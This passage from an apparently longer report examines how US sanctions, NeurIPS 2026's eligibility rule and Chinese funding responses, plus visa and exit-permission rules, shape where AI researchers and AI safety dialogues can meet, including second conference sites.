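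NeurIPS at first defended the clause, saying it was "about legal requirements that apply to the NeurIPS Foundation" and that NeurIPS was taking legal advice, according to the WIRED report *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

CAST condemned the conference on 26 March and announced its funding measures soon afterwards. WIRED dates the measures to 26 March, while CAST's statement is dated 27 March. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Yicai Global (2026), a Shanghai business news service, reported the news at 11:06 on 27 March, when it was still the evening of 26 March in the United States.

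NeurIPS apologised on X on 27 March, almost certainly after CAST had acted. In a statement on its website, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team, denied intending to go beyond its legal duties, and accepted responsibility. It also changed the link and limited the ban to the SDN list. It described the organising committee, the scientists who run this year's conference, as "particularly saddened" to learn of the mistake, which suggests that they had not known what the clause would do.

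### What each American list forbids

Much of the confusion came from treating several American lists as one. Their effects on a conference are very different.

| List | Who keeps it | Main effect | Papers and peer review | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury (OFAC) | Freezes assets and bans almost all dealings with US persons | NeurIPS treats both as prohibited; no court has ruled on peer review | Paying a fee is a dealing; a speech alone may be lawful under narrow conditions |
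| Non-SDN list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury (OFAC) | Bars US persons from trading the companies' listed securities | No restriction | No restriction |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Requires a licence to export controlled goods and technology to listed bodies | Commerce cleared peer review in 2019 | No ban, but sharing unpublished controlled technology could break export law |

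Huawei is on the Entity List and the Treasury's list of military-industrial companies. Neither Huawei nor the chipmaker SMIC is on the SDN list, but Caixin's digest places both there, along with SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision. If the digest were right, a ban limited to the SDN list would still have covered Huawei's researchers, and the apology would make little sense.

Other reports also disagree about which list NeurIPS used. Yicai Global's news flash said that NeurIPS had excluded bodies on the "entity list". Tang Shihua (2026), writing for the same outlet on the same day in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, instead named the SDN list and said it included about 873 Chinese entities. WIRED described the linked database as including the Entity List, but the tool that The Transmitter identified is OFAC's and searches the Treasury's lists, not the Commerce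 Department's.

The distinction hardly matters for Huawei, which would have been covered under either version of the link. Tencent's case is less clear. WIRED named it among the companies affected, probably because the Pentagon added it to a separate list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. OFAC doesn't keep that list, so the clause may never have applied to Tencent's researchers, although two of them reportedly gave up senior roles over it.

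The remaining ban is narrow for an academic conference, though perhaps less narrow than some reports imply. WIRED described the SDN list as mainly for terrorist groups and criminal organisations. OFAC also uses it against companies that trade in Iranian oil or supply Russia's army, which helps explain why several hundred Chinese entities are on it. Caixin's digest reported no Chinese universities on the list as of late March, but because the digest was mistaken about Huawei, the Treasury's own list is a safer source for worried authors.

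### Whether peer review is a "service"

NeurIPS's current rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, describes peer review, editing and publishing for an SDN as "strictly prohibited", though whether the law prohibits them is less settled.

In 2004, OFAC reversed its ruling that American journals needed government permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. This allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of computer science, to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The reversal helps NeurIPS, but it concerned authors in embargoed countries, and an organisation that OFAC has listed by name is a harder case.

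Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", such as finished books and articles. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that this exemption may not cover peer review, because reviewers help improve unfinished work. Unlike a library that buys the printed paper, a reviewer who asks for another experiment is arguably doing something for the author.

Attendance raises a slightly different question. In the 2024 settlement of *GPE v. OFAC*, the office accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference is not necessarily a prohibited service. Its conditions included no financial transactions and no technical assistance. A free public lecture might meet them, but NeurIPS charges for registration, and much of the conversation at a poster session is technical advice, so the settlement would do little to reassure its lawyers.

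The Entity List caused a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei, IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers, and the CCF reacted much as it did in 2026. The dispute ended after the department clarified that export rules did not restrict peer review. OFAC has issued no such clarification for NeurIPS. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver. A written answer from OFAC would protect the foundation better than its own reading of an unclear law.

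### The rule authors now face

The current rule excludes SDNs and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with one. The conference does not define affiliation. A full-time employee of a listed company counts, but a doctoral student who spent one summer there might not.

Organisers can find most affiliations without asking. In the current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to keep an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and to list even part-time consulting and sabbaticals. An incomplete profile can lead to rejection without review.

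The handbook also forbids adding or removing authors after the abstract deadline. Suppose five people submit a paper in May and the Treasury puts one author's employer on the SDN list in August. The other four can't save the paper by removing that person's name. They could ask the organisers for an exception, or withdraw the paper and try another conference. A cautious team might therefore leave out a colleague whose employer is not yet on any relevant list but looks likely to be sanctioned.

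The organisers rewrote the rule because of a legal mix-up, but the corrected text also contains an error. NeurIPS places OFAC in the State Department, and its handbook refers authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines", although OFAC is part of the Treasury. The error probably harms nobody who follows the link.

### What CAST stopped funding and counting

Measures by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) affect Chinese researchers whose institutions are not on any American list. On 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026). It redirected the money to conferences in China and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". Researchers with another grant or an employer who paid could still go to Sydney, but a student who depended on CAST for the fare would have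 to find another sponsor or stay at home.

CAST also stopped accepting papers from NeurIPS 2026 as "representative achievements", the work that applicants put forward as their best, in applications for projects it funds. The statement covers only those projects and only the 2026 conference, though some accounts suggest a broader effect. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, for example, links CAST's recognition directly to tenure reviews and institutional rankings. CAST still recognises the academic influence of these papers if China's national scientific societies evaluate them fairly, a proviso that most reports left out.

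Formally, then, a Chinese university could still count a NeurIPS publication towards a promotion. A young researcher may not want to rely on that, since promotion committees can consider CAST's attitude as well as its wording. A former area chair described to The Wire China a fear of seeming "politically incorrect", which would be reasonable even if no committee ever rejected anyone over a NeurIPS paper.

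The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its position despite the apology, and there has been no public sign of a reversal since. The CCF had made a conditional threat, and NeurIPS changed the rule two days later. It is less clear whether the CCF ever told its members they could resume reviewing.

### Participation in the 2026 conference

The submission deadline was in May, so authors had more than a month after the apology to decide whether to submit. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that the choice was difficult because his collaborators worked in different regions and companies and had different constraints. A boycott can therefore affect authors who don't support it, since a group may send its paper elsewhere if even one co-author is reluctant to submit to NeurIPS.

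Comparing Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026 would be the obvious way to measure the effect, but NeurIPS had published no comparable breakdown by country when the 2026 conference opened. It received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 papers as posters. A larger total in 2026 wouldn't rule out a fall in submissions from China, because growth elsewhere could easily hide it. Total submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025.

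The indirect evidence is mixed. In August, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102, but it did not say where the organisers came from. Later in the year, after dealing with authors and the waiting list, it reopened registration to the general public for the remaining places in Sydney and Atlanta. Some of those places could have been left by missing Chinese participants, but the cost of flying to Australia or the decision to spread the conference over three cities could also explain them.

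Some researchers in mainland China remained involved. Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and a researcher from the Chinese company Ant Group is among the chairs of the evaluations and datasets track. Liu Tieyan is the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易). Chinese media celebrated the invitation openly, which suggests that taking part had not become unacceptable.

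None of the four best papers lists a mainland Chinese institution. The winners came from institutions including the University of Maryland, Nvidia, MIT and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, according to 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026). One runner-up, on the theory of data compression, has an author affiliated with the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Four papers out of thousands are far too few to reveal a boycott, and the jury's preferences in learning theory are unrelated to sanctions.

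IJCAI, the August conference in Bremen, is a more useful comparison. The CCF had downgraded it from A to B, yet Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total. Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate how much CCF ratings influence where researchers submit. That is plausible, but Leiphone gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so submissions may still have fallen. A lower rating also differs from a call to boycott, since authors who ignore a boycott risk looking disloyal rather than just losing some credit.

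The available evidence rules out a complete Chinese withdrawal from NeurIPS but can't distinguish a small boycott from a fairly large one. The organisers could publish the missing comparison quickly because they already have every author's affiliation.

### Whether Chinese pressure forced the reversal

CAST accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang reported. The CCF said that barring particular institutions politicised academic exchange, and demanded that all institutions have equal rights to submit papers. NeurIPS did not grant that demand and still bars institutions on the SDN list.

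The complaint is strong against the original clause, which would have excluded Huawei's researchers although no law required it. It is weaker against the current clause, because the foundation's directors can't change American law and could face penalties for breaking it. They do have the power to change the board's membership, however. In 2025 the public list of board members included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, although such institutions supply a large share of the papers. A Chinese member might have noticed what the link covered before authors did.

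*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that the reversal came so quickly because the conference depends on Chinese researchers. It estimates that mainland institutions account for 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers. This seems low given AI World's finding that China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025, but losing even that share would hurt the conference. Losing reviewers may matter more. NeurIPS used 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs in 2025, nearly all volunteers, and it can't replace a large group of them in the few weeks available for reviewing.

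If Chinese researchers had followed the CCF's boycott and stopped both submitting and reviewing, NeurIPS would have had fewer papers to review, which would have partly offset the loss of reviewers. The greater danger was that researchers would refuse to review but still submit, since a paper helps a career much more than a review does.

NeurIPS attributed the error in the clause to a simple miscommunication. That explains the error, but not why the organisers defended the clause before correcting it. The protests probably made them check. Some of the protest came from outside China. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive", and Tan's refusal came from Singapore.

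Bargaining power therefore explains how quickly NeurIPS reversed itself better than it explains what NeurIPS changed. NeurIPS dropped a restriction it had never needed and kept the one it believes the law requires, even though CAST and the CCF objected to both. If the law had covered Huawei, the same threats would have forced the foundation to choose between losing Chinese authors and breaking American law, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the law.

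Pressure could also come from Washington. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told WIRED that having Chinese researchers at NeurIPS benefits the United States, but that some American officials want the two countries' scientists to work apart. The Treasury could keep a Chinese university out of the conference without a new visa rule by putting it on the SDN list. Under its existing policy, NeurIPS would then stop accepting the university's papers, whether the authors planned to present in Atlanta, Paris or Sydney.

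## How travel rules affect the choice of venue

An American organiser who moves a conference abroad is still bound by US sanctions law, but a different government checks people on arrival. Organisers of small AI safety dialogues can choose almost any city, though they rarely explain their choice publicly.

### Where the dialogues have met

IDAIS has met twice in England, twice in China and once in Italy. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research non-profit FAR.AI, lists the first three venues. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the fourth meeting, and Tsinghua AIR gives the date and place of the fifth.

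| Meeting | Dates | Venue | Partner organisation | Larger event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, a country house | None named | UK AI Safety Summit, from 1 November |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, a hotel | Beijing Academy of AI | None named |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | None named |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not named | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | World AI Conference, from 26 July |
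| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None named |

The organisers give their aims for some of these meetings, but not their reasons for choosing the cities. The Oxford group met just before the British government's summit, partly to inform talks between governments. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists in Beijing spent the first day on a joint statement and the second presenting it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.ai. They held similar meetings in Shanghai the following year. The Berggruen Institute owns the Venice venue, where the audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

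IDAIS has never met in the United States, but the published accounts contain no statement that American visas are the reason. Britain and Italy, where it has met, also require visas from Chinese scientists, so an organiser trying mainly to avoid visas would have chosen other countries. A willing local partner, a convenient date and access to officials explain the choices at least as well. Officials and company heads are much easier to gather for an afternoon in their own city than abroad.

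Singapore's government held the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025, while the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, was under way in the city. Over 100 people attended, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. Euronews (2025) reported that they came from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and that Singapore had not wanted to wait for the next global summit, in India in 2026. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the resulting research agenda, told Euronews that the Paris summit in February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

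*Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post by officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives another motive, which is Singapore's wish to bring Southeast Asian perspectives to global discussions. The officials don't mention visas. They also don't mention the ICLR conference, although its convenience is obvious and FAR.AI held its own *Singapore Alignment Workshop* around it.

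Singapore repeated the exchange on 17 to 19 May 2026 at a hotel on the island of Sentosa, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. ICLR had gone to Rio de Janeiro that year, so the exchange no longer depended on a big conference to bring people to the city. (IMDA's page dates the first exchange to May 2025, which is when the government published the results.)

Shanghai has a similar attraction every July, the World AI Conference. *Special Edition*, a newsletter by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because so many experts are already in town. During the 2026 conference, the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and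 Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Attaching a small meeting to a large one saves guests a journey, and they may need only one visa or one exit approval for both. But guests then face the same entry problems for the small meeting as for the large one. Anyone refused a visa for NeurIPS in San Diego would also have missed a safety dialogue held beside it. The people who choose venues for large conferences therefore have some influence over which safety researchers can meet, though they probably don't think about it much.

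### Advice on neutral ground

In their 2023 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the fullest published advice on safety dialogues, Guest and colleagues suggest choosing a location that is comfortable and easy to reach, gives participants chances to socialise, and gives neither side symbolic control. They take these criteria from a handbook by an experienced organiser of track II meetings. Ease of access depends on visas as well as flights, and they note that visa problems kept some scientists away from the Pugwash Conferences.

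The guide's examples of neutral ground are Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing. IDAIS has met in neither. Moving between English and Chinese hosts may be another way to be fair, since each side takes a turn travelling, though the organisers haven't described it as a policy. Someone still faces the harder journey every time, and different people may drop out of each meeting, which makes it difficult to build trust from one meeting to the next.

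A city can also be neutral for one purpose but not for another. London has strong universities and no special claim on either side's technology, but Britain is an American ally, which matters to Chinese participants because of Beijing's 2025 travel advice. Guest and colleagues write that most third countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so inviting more countries can make a dialogue feel tilted against China. Most of the cities with the best facilities are also in allied countries.

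The guide's advice on location covers the visa a guest needs to enter the host country but not the permission they may need to leave their own. The omission is understandable, because the guide came out more than a year before journalists reported limits on travel by Chinese AI specialists. Before settling on a city, an organiser who uses the guide now should also ask each Chinese guest whether they need approval to travel and whether the destination affects their chances of getting it.

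### Entry rules in six cities

The table compares six plausible venues for a short scientific visit in late 2026, for people with ordinary passports and no other residence rights.

| City | Mainland Chinese citizen | US citizen | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | B-1 visa, after an interview | No visa | Refusal or delay of the US visa |
| London | Visitor visa | No visa, but an online travel authorisation | UK visa, and Chinese advice about American allies |
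| Geneva | Schengen short-stay visa | No visa for up to 90 days in any 180 | Getting exit approval early enough to apply for the visa |
| Singapore | No visa for up to 30 days | No visa for a short visit | Chinese exit permission |
| Hong Kong | Mainland travel permit with an endorsement for the trip | No visa for up to 90 days | Mainland approval, and the city's password law |
| Shanghai | No visa | Visa, or up to 240 hours in transit to a third country or region | American employers' rules and fear of detention |

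The Singapore rule for Chinese citizens and the Shanghai transit rule come from recent official notices. The London, Geneva and Hong Kong rules are long-standing, but their details may have changed, so travellers should check with the host government before booking.

Singapore is the only one of the six where an ordinary passport from either country is enough. Its visa exemption for Chinese citizens took effect on 9 February 2024, according to ICA (2024), Singapore's immigration authority. That was over a year before the first safety exchange. Chinese diplomatic, public affairs and service passports also qualify, according to *Entry and Visa Requirements for foreigners* from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which helps state university professors who may have to use a public affairs passport for an official trip.

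Visa-free entry helps partly by saving time. An engineer whose exit approval arrives ten days before a meeting can still fly to Singapore, but would probably miss a meeting in London or Geneva, even if the visa would otherwise be easy to get. A UK visitor visa usually takes about three weeks, and the normal limit for a Swiss visa decision is 15 days. Applying for the visa before getting exit approval avoids some of the delay, unless the employer is holding the passport.

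Geneva has a procedural advantage over San Francisco. Switzerland applies the Schengen rules, which require officials to give reasons for refusing a short-stay visa and allow the applicant to appeal. The appeal would usually end after the meeting, but an organiser could at least learn what went wrong before the next one.

A meeting in Hong Kong could easily run into problems on both sides, even though the visa rules are convenient. Americans can enter without a visa, and mainland engineers don't need one from a foreign consulate. But the engineers normally need a travel permit and an endorsement from mainland authorities, so the government whose permission is in doubt controls this step as well. American guests have to consider the 2026 rule on handing over passwords.

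Americans can enter Shanghai without a visa for up to ten days if they are travelling on to a third country or region. Shanghai Municipal Government's *240-hour visa-free transit policy* (2026) requires an onward ticket with a confirmed seat and date. Flying from San Francisco to Shanghai, then to Tokyo and home, should qualify, but a simple return ticket doesn't. Ten days is plenty for a safety dialogue, since the longest IDAIS meeting lasted four days.

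The 240-hour visa-free transit policy is slightly less clear on whether the dialogue itself is allowed. The National Immigration Administration's *Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam Added to Countries Eligible for 240-Hour Visa-Free Transit* (2026) permits tourism, business and visits under the policy, but requires a visa for work, study and news reporting. It doesn't mention conferences. An unpaid guest at a closed workshop is probably making a business visit or something similar, but someone teaching a paid short course probably isn't. Americans who expect to go more than once are better off with an ordinary visa of the right type.

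Many other Western researchers can enter China more easily than Americans can. On 1 December 2026 China extended visa-free entry for citizens of 49 countries to the end of 2028, according to Xinhua's *China decides to extend visa-free policy for 49 countries* (2026). *中方将对49国单方面免签政策延期至2028年底 名单公布* (李, 2026) reproduces the full list, which includes Britain, Canada, France, Switzerland, Japan and Australia but not the United States. The policy allows stays of up to 30 days and expressly covers exchange visits, which describes a safety dialogue better than anything in the transit rule. If an organiser moves a dialogue to Shanghai, a Canadian professor can book a return flight, but an American has to get a visa or travel home through a third country such as Japan.

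### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how entry and exit barriers affect the choice of venue differently.

Suppose an organiser invites ten engineers from Chinese companies and ten researchers from the United States. The organiser wants as many cross-bloc pairs as possible, meaning pairs of one engineer and one researcher who both attend and so could talk. If the two groups' attendance is independent, the expected number of pairs is the expected number of engineers who attend multiplied by the expected number of researchers who attend.

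Each of the ten engineers in China has a 0.3 chance of getting permission to leave the country. An engineer with permission has a 0.5 chance of getting a US visa, but can always enter Singapore. All ten can attend a meeting in Shanghai because they don't need exit permission. Each American is certain to attend in San Francisco, and has a 0.9 chance of attending in Singapore and a 0.4 chance in Shanghai.

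| Venue (all figures invented) | Engineers expected | Americans expected | Pairs if exit permission is 0.3 | Pairs if exit permission is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.5, rising to 4 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Singapore | 3, rising to 8 | 9 | 27 | 72 |
| Shanghai | 10 | 4 | 40 | 40 |

The expected number of pairs is 40 in Shanghai, even though most of the Americans stay at home. In Singapore it is 90 times the chance of exit permission, so Singapore is better than Shanghai once that chance passes about 0.44. At 0.3, Shanghai is the best venue, with 40 pairs to Singapore's 27. At 0.8, Singapore is the best, with 72. San Francisco does not match Shanghai until the chance reaches 0.8.

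Singapore produces 1.8 times as many pairs as San Francisco at every level of exit permission. The ratio is constant because the same proportion of engineers can leave China for either city. A neutral venue removes an entry barrier, but engineers still need permission to leave China. If the United States gave a visa to every engineer who had that permission, San Francisco would produce 30 pairs at the lower exit rate, which is twice as many as before but still fewer than Shanghai.

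The result is sensitive to the invented figure of 40 per cent for the share of Americans willing to go to Shanghai. At the lower exit rate, Singapore would be the better venue if that share were below 27 per cent. In a group of ten, a single well-publicised detention or one university's travel ban could plausibly make that much difference.

Counting pairs also weights every conversation equally. People may speak less frankly in Shanghai, particularly if the Americans have left their laptops at home and assume that someone is listening. With the same invented inputs, if a conversation in Shanghai is less than about two-thirds as useful as one in Singapore, the organiser should choose Singapore even at the lower exit rate. But the model leaves out the officials and chief executives whom IDAIS guests met in Beijing and Shanghai, and those meetings may be more useful to an organiser than several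 extra engineers.

The assumption that each engineer's permission is a separate event is probably wrong too, because an agency might approve or reject the whole meeting. If each engineer has a separate 0.3 chance of permission, the chance that none reaches Singapore is only about 3 per cent. If one official decides for all ten, with the same chance of approval, it is 70 per cent. The expected number of pairs is 27 in both cases, but the second is much riskier for an organiser who has booked a hotel for twenty. The Americans might also cancel if they heard that no engineers were coming, which would break the assumption that the two groups are independent.

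Exit permission may also depend on the destination. If officials still follow the 2025 advice about American allies, holding a meeting in Singapore might improve Chinese guests' chances of both leaving China and entering the host country, though nobody outside the approval system knows by how much. An organiser could learn something by asking guests to request permission for two cities, but they might reasonably not want to draw more attention to themselves with a second request.

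The 0.3 figure is meant for company engineers, not senior professors. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang came to London in April 2026, so some prominent Chinese academics could still travel to an American ally. If a dialogue needs only people like them, London or Geneva may work well. If it needs more than two or three Chinese engineers who have tested unreleased models, it may have to meet in China, with Americans who are willing to go.

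### Visa refusals in the 1950s and the principle of free movement

American visa checks have kept scientists away from meetings before. The Internal Security Act of 1950 barred foreigners who were or had been members of communist organisations, and officials often applied it broadly. In 1951 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, applied for a visa to attend a nuclear physics conference in Chicago. The United States neither issued nor refused the visa, and he missed the conference. Applicants in administrative processing today can also be left waiting without a decision.

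Other well-known scientists had similar trouble. In 1954 the United States refused a visa to Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate who had planned to spend a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had published a special issue on American visa policy and foreign scientists in October 1952.

The US government also kept some of its own scientists at home. In 1952 the State Department denied the chemist Linus Pauling a passport, so he missed a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins. Moving the meeting to Geneva would not have helped him. The Supreme Court limited this practice in 1958, when it ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that Congress had not authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations.

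The first Pugwash Conference met in 1957 in a Canadian village offered as a venue by Cyrus Eaton, a businessman born there. Guest and colleagues note that the conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of their money came from Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. A neutral country is not much use as a venue if participants or their governments distrust the host. An organiser who accepts a free venue in Singapore today from a company with business in Beijing or Washington could have the same problem.

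The International Science Council, a federation of academies and scientific unions, has a principle in its statutes that science requires "freedom of movement, association, expression and communication for scientists". Its members include the US National Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology, which stopped funding attendance at NeurIPS in 2026.

The principle doesn't bind governments, and neither consulates nor Chinese ministries have to consult the Council. It is most useful for putting pressure on a host country. A scientific union can tell the government that it will hold its congress elsewhere unless all genuine participants get visas, and a city that wants the hotel bookings may lobby on the union's behalf. This threat has little force when a scientist's own country won't let them leave, because the union has no meeting there to move. It may be weak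 even for a conference in San Francisco, because consular officers in Beijing or Guangzhou decide individual cases and the city has no authority over them.

### The UN dialogue in New York

The next large test of American entry rules is the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in New York in May 2027. The first session was in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that the second will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments committed to the dialogue. The date and place therefore fit the UN's calendar, and there is no sign that scientists' visas influenced the choice of New York.

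The United States has duties in New York that it doesn't have in San Diego or San Francisco. In the headquarters agreement of 1947 it promised the UN not to impede travel to or from the headquarters district, the UN's site in Manhattan, by several groups of people:

- representatives of member states, and UN officials
- experts on missions for the UN
- accredited journalists
- representatives of non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN
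- others whom the UN invites to the district on official business

These duties apply regardless of the relations between the governments concerned. If a visitor needs a visa, the United States must issue it free of charge and "as promptly as possible".

The agreement clearly covers a member of China's official delegation. It should also cover a Chinese scientist on the UN's 40-member scientific panel who comes to work on the panel's report. Whether it covers an engineer from a private company in Hangzhou is much less certain. The last category in the list should apply if the UN invites the engineer by name to speak in a session, but the ordinary B-1 rules probably apply if the engineer only registers for a reception at a university across town. Many people could fall between these two cases, because participants also come from outside government.

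The UN could remove some of the doubt by sending early, personal invitations that describe the guest's official role. The agreement's word "promptly" sets no deadline, and an invitation sent in April would leave very little time before a May meeting. Organisers of private safety dialogues should be careful about relying on the same invitations, because the agreement protects travel only to the UN's own site. The United States otherwise keeps control over where foreigners may go and how long they may stay, so the agreement would not protect travel to a dialogue in San Francisco the following week.

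The United States has sometimes refused visas despite its 1947 headquarters agreement with the UN. When Congress approved the agreement, it added that nothing in the text reduced the country's right to protect its security, and American officials have relied on that language since. The UN has disputed that reading. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials before the General Assembly's annual meeting, and Abbas spoke by video.

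The disputes over US visas for UN meetings concerned political leaders, so they don't show that the United States would turn away AI scientists. But they do show that the UN can't force the host country to issue a visa in time for a meeting, and that moving the meeting takes a vote of governments. The organizers of a small safety dialogue can change its venue by sending a few emails and giving up a deposit.

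The agreement also does not require China to let anyone travel. Beijing will presumably approve its own delegates, but an engineer the UN invites personally may still need an employer's consent and an agency's approval. The next session may be the last, because the UN's current mandate allows the dialogue to meet only once more, as participants noted in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised.

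## Second sites and remote attendance

A small safety dialogue can move to Singapore fairly easily, but organisers of a conference for 25,000 people have to book a convention centre years ahead. If a government tightens its visa rules in the meantime, they can open a second site in another country, relax their rules for authors who can't come, or let people take part by video.

### Mexico City

NeurIPS first opened a second official site in 2025, in Mexico City, while the main conference met in San Diego. It did so because of "skyrocketing attendance" and the trouble some people had had getting visas (NeurIPS, 2025). It planned for about 500 people at the Mexico City site and gave priority to authors with accepted papers who couldn't travel to San Diego.

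The NeurIPS (2025) programme page listed eight workshops, eight tutorials and about 240 posters at a hotel in Mexico City from 30 November to 5 December. The keynotes were live-streamed from San Diego. Four of the five sessions of talks on accepted papers were shown on screens in both cities, and people in Mexico City could watch the fifth only on their own devices. Tickets cost $200 for students and $445 for academics, and did not include entry to the San Diego meeting.

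A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 463 registrations for Mexico City, roughly 24,500 for San Diego and 2,366 for virtual attendance. These figures count registrations rather than actual attendance, and they add up to about 950 more than the stated total. Mexico City, the second site, nearly filled but accounted for less than 2 per cent of in-person registrations.

NeurIPS advertised "lower visa barriers for many participants" at its second site in Mexico, but mainland Chinese citizens generally need a visa for Mexico too. Mexico waives the requirement for people with a valid visa for the United States or certain other rich countries, but this rarely helps people who have just been refused a US visa. Travellers from China without a US visa also had to avoid American airports, because the United States requires a visa even to change planes. Latin American researchers probably gained more, since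 they had a shorter journey and NeurIPS promoted the site as a place to meet the region's AI community, but NeurIPS published no breakdown of attendance by nationality.

### EurIPS in Copenhagen

European researchers organised EurIPS in a few months, with NeurIPS's endorsement, so that people could present NeurIPS papers in Copenhagen that same week. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers that helped to run the event, put attendance at about 2,200, nearly five times the number of registrations in Mexico City.

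EurIPS, in Copenhagen, was an optional extra, not a formal substitute for the main conference. Belgrave, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told authors in the *NeurIPS 2025 July Newsletter* that they "must still plan to present" in San Diego or Mexico City. An author with no American visa and no co-author to send would still have needed to get to Mexico.

On the last day of EurIPS 2025, the organisers polled the audience on why they had come. *EurIPS 2025 an experiment with major impact but what comes next* (DTU Compute, 2025), an article from the Danish university department where two of the organisers work, reports that 20 per cent chose European collaboration, 15 per cent climate, 15 per cent European sovereignty and 14 per cent a preference for smaller events. *Some thoughts on the train back from EurIPS 2025* (Marion, 2025) does mention visas, but as one of nine arguments for decentralised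 conferences that came up in conversation there.

The poll is weak evidence about people with serious visa problems, because anyone who couldn't get into Denmark wasn't there to vote. Chinese citizens need a Schengen visa for Copenhagen, as they do for Paris or Geneva. EurIPS seems mainly to have served Europeans who could have flown to California but preferred not to.

### Second sites inside China

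In 2025, IJCAI held its main meeting in Montreal from 16 to 22 August and a second one in Guangzhou from 29 to 31 August. In its call for papers, IJCAI described the Guangzhou meeting as support for authors who might have difficulty getting Canadian visas.

Under IJCAI's (2025) registration rules, one fee covered both cities, and authors who couldn't reach Montreal had to present in Guangzhou. People refused a Canadian visa could then ask for a letter supporting a Chinese visa application, so foreigners could use the second site too. AIhub's *What's coming up at #IJCAI2025* (2025) lists invited talks, workshops, tutorials and competitions in Guangzhou as well as papers. IJCAI's *Author Presentation Requirements* (2025) allowed regular talks of up to 12 minutes in Montreal but only 6 in Guangzhou.

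IJCAI's social media posts, which Lightnews (2025) copied, show speakers in Guangzhou from Beihang University, Dalian University of Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These are only a few examples, but mainland authors were the obvious beneficiaries because they needed neither a foreign visa nor permission to leave China.

A site in China allows more Chinese papers to be presented but does little to bring researchers from the two blocs together. Counted as in the earlier venue example, ten engineers in Guangzhou and ten Americans in Montreal make no pairs. An American could have attended both meetings on one ticket, but that meant two weeks away and a flight across the Pacific. Researchers remain separated whenever they choose between sites according to their passports, even if the keynotes are streamed.

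Other fields are also trying second sites. IEEE VIS's *Satellite Events in Paris, France and Tianjin, China* (2026) announced two extra sites for people unable to travel to the United States for a visualisation conference in Boston. The organisers cited uncertainty about visas, but also a 2024 survey in which members mentioned cost, time, accessibility, the environment and safety.

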